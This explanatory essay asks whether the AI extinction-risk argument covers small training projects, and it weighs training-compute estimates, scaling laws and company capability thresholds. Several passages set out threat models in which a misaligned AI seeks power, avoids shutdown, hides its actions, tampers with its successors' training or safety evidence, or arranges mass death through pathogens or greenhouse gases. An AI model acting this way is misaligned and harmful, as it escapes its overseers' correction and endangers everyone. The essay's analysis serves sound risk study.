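# Does the AI extinction-risk argument apply to projects of any size, or only to the largest training runs?

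## What does the extinction-risk argument say, and where does size come into it?

The AI extinction-risk argument holds that if people build artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than themselves, using anything like present methods, every human could well die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a version of it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended a starker one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Some of the people who now accept the argument are building such AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10–20%. The leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky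 and Soares work, says over 90% if governments do not step in.

Most of this debate concerns a few very large companies. Many smaller groups also train AI models, and whether the argument counts against them too depends on its premises.

### The premises

MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the argument as its firmest believers hold it. It starts from the claim that AI progress won't naturally stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI that can do AI research can help improve itself. As a precedent, MIRI cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of the board game Go to far surpassing every human player in three days. The end point is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

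The next step in the argument is that developers cannot yet reliably set the goals of such a system. They make a modern AI by running a training algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue. MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would stay safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit. Inner alignment is getting any particular goal into the system at all, which MIRI thinks is the more fundamental problem. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for junk food.

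Most goals would then put the system in conflict with people. "Goal" here means an outcome the system keeps steering towards, as the chess program Stockfish steers towards a win whatever its opponent does. It doesn't imply feelings. For almost any goal, a system does better if it stays switched on and controls more resources, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. But people use those resources, and they might switch the system off.

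The last premise is that nobody could undo the first failure. Engineers usually learn from breakdowns, but MIRI argues that tests on a system too weak to take over reveal little about one that is strong enough, so safety methods have to work on the first system that could take over.

Other versions use different premises. Joe Carlsmith's, as Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six about the period to 2070: (1) it will become possible and financially feasible to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over humans; (5) this will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. *An artificially structured argument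 for expecting AGI ruin* has five premises and is about "STEM-level" AI, meaning AI that can do science and engineering.

None of these premises specifies a number of chips or people. Carlsmith's "financially feasible" comes closest, but it sets a maximum cost, not a minimum, so the premise is easier to satisfy as dangerous systems get cheaper. Size matters only if someone adds the empirical claim that, at a given date, nobody can reach the dangerous level of ability with less than a certain amount of computing. If that claim is true, a project using less than that amount cannot itself cause the catastrophe, but without the claim, a project's small size does not rule this out.

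The amount of computation needed also changes. *AI software progress*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing behind AI, describes how better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. So even if an exemption for small projects is correct when it is made, it could be wrong a few years later.

### How to measure a training run

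Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and the training process slightly corrects the parameters after each batch. Running the finished model is called inference.

A developer can build on an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a narrower set of examples. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

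The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step. People write these large totals as powers of ten. Each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or ten times as much, so 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times 10^21 FLOP.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give two ways to estimate the total. One is to count operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts as 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections on the way back costs about twice as much, another 4. Hence the rule of thumb:

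training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Text used twice in training counts twice. For models that activate only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend much of the time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

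A laboratory with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, can do about 8 × 10^21 FLOP in thirty days at 40% utilisation (8 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds). By the first rule, that is about enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text (6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 = 8.4 × 10^21). Epoch AI works through a run of the same size, OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT, which took roughly 2,500 chip-days on the hardware of the time, compared with 240 on the H100s.

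Epoch AI names Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The eight-chip laboratory would need some 5,000 years to match it. At least one newer model has probably used more compute than Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) relays in the newsletter post *AI*. The other figures below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

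| Training run | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the eight-chip run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa Large (Facebook) | 2019 | 8.5 × 10^21 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 37 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,500 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 60,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | about 120,000 |

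Companies rarely publish these totals, and Epoch AI allows for errors of about thirtyfold either way in its most speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4. Even if the Grok 4 figure were off by that much, the gap would still be more than a thousandfold. The system in the first row, MIRI's own example of a leap past human ability, took less than a tenth of the computation used in the eight-chip run, although it could only play Go.

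The most capable models also don't always come from the largest runs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training stages, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even 10^26 FLOP is 12,000 times what the eight chips can perform in a month.

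### What counts as small

A small project here mainly means one whose own training uses at least a thousand times less compute than the largest runs of its day. Those runs now use about 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is about 10^24. Training at that scale would take about a thousand H100s a month, which is more than a hobbyist could afford. The threshold rises as the largest runs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that produces a thousandfold increase in a little over four years. A run of 10^24 FLOP was among the largest in the world at the end of 2021.

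People also call a project small because it has few staff or little money, but neither closely matches how much compute it uses. Ten people with a rich backer can rent a large cluster, while a team inside a giant company may run experiments that use very little compute. The final training run is only part of a developer's spending on compute, because experiments use compute too. Epoch AI estimated research spending and the cost of final runs separately for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

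Building on an existing model also makes a project's compute harder to count. Suppose the eight-chip laboratory spends its month fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose training took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning adds less than 0.2% to that total. Epoch AI's convention is to include the base model in a system's training compute and to record the fine-tuning in a separate column. The project's own training is small, but the resulting system took several hundred times more compute than the project could have supplied. Distilling a stronger model has a similar effect, because someone else supplied the compute to train it.

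### Direct danger and contribution

A project can matter to the argument in two ways. It may produce a catastrophic system itself, and the chance of this is its direct danger. It may also make a contribution, which means adding to the chance or speed of someone else producing such a system. A group that publishes a more efficient training method makes a contribution if a larger laboratory adopts it, even if the group's own models could not hurt anyone. A group that works in secret might pose a direct danger but contribute little to what others build.

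The compute calculations mainly concern direct danger. A project's contribution depends on whether what it learns or releases is useful to others, and a run that uses little compute can be very useful. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Epoch AI lists the original at 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a thousandth of the eight-chip run and roughly 900 times less than Google's translation system from the year before. Nobody had reason to fear that model, but every system in the lower half of the table descends from it. This example was chosen with hindsight, though. Most low-compute runs change nothing, and Google had a large staff and plenty of money.

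### Two answers, and a refusal of the question

Yudkowsky and Soares give the broadest answer. The central sentence of their book, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, begins "If any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" and ends by saying that everyone will die. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's companion site, extends this conclusion from AI systems to the methods used to build them. It argues that better algorithms are "just as deadly as better hardware", and that if powerful AI ever became trainable on consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. It therefore calls for governments to outlaw the publication of clever new AI algorithms. The concern is chiefly that small projects could contribute to superintelligence, and secondarily that they could become dangerous themselves if consumer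 hardware were ever enough. This does not imply that a month of training on eight chips could kill anyone today, and the "off switch" that MIRI wants first is aimed at frontier development.

Someone can also accept every premise and apply them only to the few largest runs. They can point to the history of AI progress, which Epoch AI describes as "dominated by scale". Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the older name of Z.ai) combined. On this view, a project using a thousandth of the frontier's compute is years behind, larger laboratories will reach any dangerous ability first, and the small project adds little to their own efforts. The open letter of March 2023 also focused on the largest runs, asking laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments". But a lead in compute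 shows only who is likely to reach a dangerous ability first, not how much compute that ability requires or whether the leaders pick up ideas from those behind them.

Others reject the argument itself. Thorstad grants that power would help with many goals but denies that AI agents would therefore pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help most people too, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model declined on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about a real superintelligence because, as MIRI points out, a system can give the approved answer to an ethical question without having the values behind it. Thorstad's complaint about the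 burden of proof is harder to dismiss: the argument depends on goals that go wrong on a catastrophic scale, but many of the stock examples involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that hoarded keys when it should have opened chests.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that the goal-directedness that makes AI products sell may be much milder than a drive to control everything. Lawfare considers Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses their case as a chain of thought experiments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) took the alignment problem seriously but thought superintelligence remote because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That reason no longer holds, since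 a year later Axios was describing leaps in the ability of frontier AI to speed up AI research. The philosophical objections do not depend on how close AI is to doing such research. Anyone they persuade has no extinction-based reason to oppose a training run of any size, so the dispute over small projects is among people who accept the argument's premises.

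## What would a dangerous AI have to be able to do, and how much training would that take?

Whether a project can be too small to be dangerous depends on which abilities a dangerous system would need and how much training it would take to produce them.

### What it would take to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) were sceptical at first. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then looked for a counterexample. Scenarios that destroyed civilisation but left survivors did not count.

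The team ruled out nuclear war as a way for an AI to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Disease came closer to causing extinction in the team's analysis. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

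Carbon dioxide alone would not make the planet uninhabitable, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more potent greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave people nowhere to live. The AI would have to organise their production without international monitors noticing.

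The team thinks an AI could not cause human extinction by accident and would need four things to cause it deliberately. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running after the people who supported it were gone. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but still opposes shutting down AI development because people care about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

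This list is hard to convert into an amount of training, because an objective isn't an ability, and control over factories and survival without people depend partly on what the AI is connected to and how automated industry is. The same model would be more dangerous in a heavily automated economy than in today's.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaigning nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, disputes how much technology the AI would need. It argues that an AI already in control of people could order one part of the population to kill the rest. It adds that past genocides needed only low technology, and that an AI that could not lose control would have billions of years to finish. If so, the AI would not need to be able to design pathogens, but it would need to be able to take power and keep it. That would still be hard, because the governments behind those genocides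 already had armies, and an AI would first have to get into a comparable position.

### Systems that help to build the dangerous one

MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets a much lower bar. Barnett asks which systems governments would have to prevent if they wanted to keep the option of halting AI development, and calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of these conditions:

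- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm;
- someone could modify it to cause such harm;
- someone could modify it to help develop a system that causes such harm.

A model might write excellent code for training other models but control no factories, be unable to deceive anyone for long, and stop running within hours if its operators left. It would lack most of what RAND's team thought an AI would need. It would still be dangerous under Barnett's definition if its work would substantially speed up the development of a system that had the capabilities it lacks. A model that refuses to do such work also counts as dangerous if someone could retrain it to comply.

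Barnett sets the bar so low because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. If the model can do AI research, running it could produce rapid algorithmic progress, which reduces the training compute needed for a given ability. The model would also be hard to get rid of. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and developers save many copies during ordinary training. Nobody has a way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

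A project could therefore be too small to train a dangerous system but large enough to run one, or to modify one that somebody else released. The original training run would still have been large, so a rule aimed at large runs could in principle have stopped it.

The definition depends on how "substantially" is interpreted, since almost any coding assistant gives AI developers some help and anyone can modify an open-weight model. Barnett interprets it narrowly enough to exclude existing systems, and thinks training runs with small compute budgets or narrow, safe purposes should remain legal. But Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a particular system could set off dangerous development by itself, or how to predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. The definition therefore includes weaker systems than RAND's team had in mind, but doesn't specify how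 much weaker.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have tried to be more specific about automated research by writing capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. As of 2 December, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the one from July. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways.

One threshold is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research,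 rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling.

"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times more training compute and methods that are three times more efficient, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so the threshold would require an 81-fold gain in a single year. Making every researcher twice as productive would probably not be enough, because doubling research input doesn't necessarily double progress.

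OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement because it could make AI harder for humans to control. AI reaches the "High" level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress beyond its historical rate, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

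Anthropic's own judgements show how fast models have approached these levels. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older and lower threshold, for automating the work of entry-level researchers, but said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

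Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, puts that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

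None of these levels is an amount of compute, and meeting Anthropic's takes more than a capable model. The AI must be able to double the progress of a company that already has a large research staff and enormous numbers of chips. A ten-person group with the same model could not advance the frontier at that rate, because it would lack the chips for the experiments. A small project is therefore unlikely to meet Anthropic's threshold, even with a model that would meet it at Anthropic. It could still meet Barnett's definition, which requires only that the system could substantially help somebody.

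Another threshold in Anthropic's policy depends even more on where a system works. It applies to misaligned AI with only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside the major AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A more capable model in a small laboratory would not have that opportunity.

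### Attempts to put a FLOP figure on it

The best-known attempts to estimate how much training compute an ability would take are from 2020 and 2023. Both were about transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI isn't the same as AI able to kill everyone, but estimating its training compute posed the same problem, because no system had the ability yet.

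In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to make rough estimates, or "anchors", of how much computation it takes to produce human-level intelligence. The lowest is roughly what a human brain performs while growing to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP, and the highest is everything that nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimate how much training it would need. Training takes far less computation if the network gets feedback after acting for a second than if it must act for months first. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to get a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI (TAI), which she moved to about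 2040 two years later.

In 2023, GPT-4's training used about twenty times as much computation as the lowest anchor, which is the computation a brain does in a lifetime. GPT-6 Astra's used nearly a thousand times as much. GPT-4 did not cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the lowest anchor was not enough with the methods of the time, though better methods might still make it enough. The highest anchor is a hundred trillion times larger than GPT-6 Astra's run, so it rules out almost no estimate of the training needed.

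Epoch AI left biology aside in its Direct Approach (2023), which starts from the way language models' errors shrink as their training grows. The year before, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published a formula for this pattern. With the central values that Epoch gives, it reads:

L = E + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is a model's average error in predicting a token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The last two terms are the model's error beyond E, which shrinks with more parameters and more training text. This extra error is what would let a careful reader tell the model's writing from a human's.

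Epoch reasons that if a judge cannot reliably tell a model's output from an expert's over the length of a scientific manuscript, the model can probably do scientific work, which Epoch treats as transformative. Its staff guessed, with 80% confidence, that a transformative model's output would have to pass for an expert's for somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. They also guessed that human judges need about 53 times more text than a perfect statistical judge would.

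The geometric midpoint of that range is about 21,000 tokens for a human judge, or 400 for a perfect one. The model's shortfall must be only about 0.006 per token for a perfect judge to need 400 tokens to reach odds of ten to one. According to the formula, the model that reaches this shortfall with the least compute has about 8 × 10^14 parameters and is trained on about 1.8 × 10^18 tokens. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens, or roughly 10^34 FLOP.

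Epoch then lowered its estimates because the method gives a soft upper bound. Imitating human writing almost perfectly may be an inefficient way to automate reasoning, and someone might find a way that needs less compute. This adjustment reduces 10^34 to between 2 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^31. Epoch's model combined its estimates with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms, and gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch described its guesses for the inputs as "highly speculative" and did not present the dates as its considered view.

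The compute figure is very sensitive to these guesses. In the formula, a tenfold increase in the length of text multiplies the required compute by about three million. If the other central values stay fixed, varying the length across the staff's range moves the result, before Epoch's adjustment, from about 10^27 FLOP to more than 10^40. That spread is almost as wide as the one between Cotra's anchors.

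The central figure assumes the methods of 2023, so it is also unclear how far today's models are from it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 27 to 216,000 over three years. GPT-6 Astra's training run would then be equivalent to between 3 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods. By this measure, the run could fall short of the compute needed for transformative AI by a factor of about a thousand, or exceed it several times over.

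Exempting small projects requires knowing a minimum, an amount of compute below which nobody can build the dangerous system. The Direct Approach instead estimates an amount that would probably be enough. If automating science takes at most 10^31 FLOP, it might still take only 10^26, or 10^23 with a method that nobody has found yet. Cotra's lowest anchor looks more like a minimum, but it describes how much a brain computes, and machines might be able to learn with less.

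### If the kind of system matters more

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter think that the type of AI matters most. They consider systems that learn to plan far ahead and get the best possible result a serious extinction risk, if sufficiently competent. They consider the risk small for systems that learn to behave like humans. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took over and let everyone die would be imitating humans very badly, and training would have corrected it long before then. They therefore want regulators to restrict long-term planners without putting heavy burdens on systems that imitate humans.

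In most of the counterarguments Cohen and Hutter discuss, some part of the imitator acquires its own goals and takes control of the rest. They reply that training pushes the whole system towards being indistinguishable from a person, so anyone who predicts such a takeover should have to justify every step of how that would happen.

A commenter named Matthew on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that imitators are probably safe but challenged an earlier step in the argument. Matthew objected that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to, so that record doesn't show what people would do with the power. Another commenter answered that few people would take large risks to become vastly richer, and that a good imitator would share this restraint. Matthew replied that many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and that it would be surprising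 if fewer than 10% did. Matthew thinks imitators are safe because they won't become powerful enough, so the argument still depends on what imitators can do.

Barnett's definition leads to an objection that I find more serious for a rule about projects.

A faithful imitation of a good AI researcher would do AI research, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once. It could help someone build a long-term planner without seizing control of anything itself. An exemption for models trained only to imitate people would also cover few of today's leading models, because developers now follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The kind of system may well affect the risk, but this later stage can be cheap enough for a small project to turn an open-weight imitator into a model trained to complete tasks.

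### If many lesser systems add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption that a single system has to do the damage. In the usual "decisive" picture, one superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many lesser harms from AI wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks already included a slow route, the gradual erosion of humanity's potential or core values.

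To illustrate the hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines a future in which fake videos, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and automated trading have weakened trust and made economies fragile. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI application in the story is an existential threat.

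If this is right, training compute is a poor guide to which projects matter. Fake-video tools and trading algorithms need far less compute than a frontier training run, and a small model that millions of people use could do more damage than a huge one that stays in a laboratory. But it would be hard to hold any one project responsible. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares the problem to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually run down their reserves and the system looks sound until a shock arrives. Each new AI project adds so little risk that a cautious decision-maker would approve it if considering it alone, but might stop all such projects if considering them together. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, doesn't settle whether to assess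 projects separately or together. She extends this to the decisive picture, since each slightly more advanced model may add only a little to the total risk.

The strongest objection to the accumulative hypothesis as an argument about extinction is that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That shows that a shock can spread fast, but not that people could never recover from it. RAND's team thought that even a launch of every nuclear weapon would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild, and the blackouts and wars Kasirzadeh describes are less severe. Her definition of existential catastrophe also includes a permanent decline that people survive, and the hypothesis is more convincing for that outcome. She gives no probability for either outcome,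 and proposes computer simulations to test how such harms might combine.

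## Does danger rise with the size of the training run?

Nobody knows how much training it would take for an AI to become able to kill everyone. A rule that covers only the largest runs can work without that knowledge, provided that danger rises with training compute steadily enough that a run a thousand times smaller than the largest is also much less dangerous.

### From compute to loss

Developers can forecast one property of a language model fairly well before they train it. This is its loss, the average error that DeepMind's 2022 formula gives from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade these off, because a larger model leaves less compute for reading text. If the developer always picks the best balance, the formula reduces to one with only compute in it:

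L = E + K / C^0.15

L is the loss, C is the training compute, K is a constant, and E is the floor, the loss a perfect predictor would have. The exponent combines the two exponents in the original formula (0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15). Formulas like this, called scaling laws, are fitted to past data. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) points out that they don't explain why loss falls this way.

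With this exponent, ten times more compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The eight-chip laboratory's month of training uses 8 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit for a small project, would leave about half as much loss above the floor as that month of training, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would leave about a sixth as much.

But loss is an average over every token, including all those where the model only has to get the spelling or the grammar right. A lower average doesn't show which abilities have improved. Forecasters therefore often add a second step, which converts loss into accuracy on a particular task with an S-shaped curve:

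accuracy = d + a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

Each task has its own fitted values of a, b, d and L₀. While the loss is far above L₀, reducing it barely changes the accuracy. Near L₀ a small reduction raises accuracy a lot, and well below L₀ the curve flattens again. The same smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a plateau on one task and a sudden jump on another. On a few tests, larger models do worse than smaller ones. Nobody can fit L₀ for seizing control of a country, because no model has done it.

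### How well compute predicts ability

Ability on ordinary tests is easier to study. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

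log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), where s is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term represents methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term represents the "secret sauce", whatever lets one company get higher scores than others from the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

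Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The regression's residual accounts for 47%, and the developer accounts for most of the other 21%. But the sample includes many variants that different people made from the same base models, and among ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. For the highest-scoring models, the regression attributes 80–90% of performance to compute. The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and by this estimate the extra compute was enough to produce the whole rise.

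That estimate uses a figure for GPT-4.5's training compute that looks too high. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues took one from the website LifeArchitect.ai, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which Epoch names as the largest known run. Dividing the GPT-4.5 figure by eight, with the regression otherwise unchanged, lowers compute's contribution from 2.9 units of log-odds to about 2.2, out of a total rise of 2.5. Compute would still be the main cause. Mertens and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they left out every figure from that website.

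The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much lower a small project's model would score. If a frontier model scores 85%, an otherwise identical model with a thousandth of the compute would score about 34%.

In practice the other terms would differ. The most efficient companies got about 60 times more out of their compute than small developers. Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. On a harder mathematics test, this within-company gap grew to 186-fold, probably because some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Compute is therefore a bad way to rank individual small models, although the typical small developer was behind the large companies in both methods and compute.

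Multiple-choice exams require only short answers, while taking power from people would require long stretches of work. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. Time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests.

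The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more compute made the time horizon 2.8 times longer, and a thousand times more made it 23 times longer. If a frontier model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, a model built by the same methods with a thousandth of the compute would manage tasks that take about one hour. The evidence is thin because it covers only two model families, the line flattens somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from other tests instead of measuring them directly.

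Both studies still suggest that, with methods held fixed, cutting compute a thousandfold greatly reduces ability on exam questions and long tasks. Neither includes the reasoning models that now lead the field, which get part of their ability from compute used after training.

### The dispute over compute as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect. How much harm a capability can do also depends on who gets hold of the model and how well society can withstand an attack or an accident. They concluded that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk" but recommended that regulators use it as an initial filter.

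Their reasons were mostly practical. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule also gets a weaker model, at least until training methods improve. The burden also falls on developers who can afford it, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold and use the results to decide which precautions to require. The European Union already regulates online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also limits compute to the role of an initial filter, because compute is an even less direct measure of risk than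 capabilities are.

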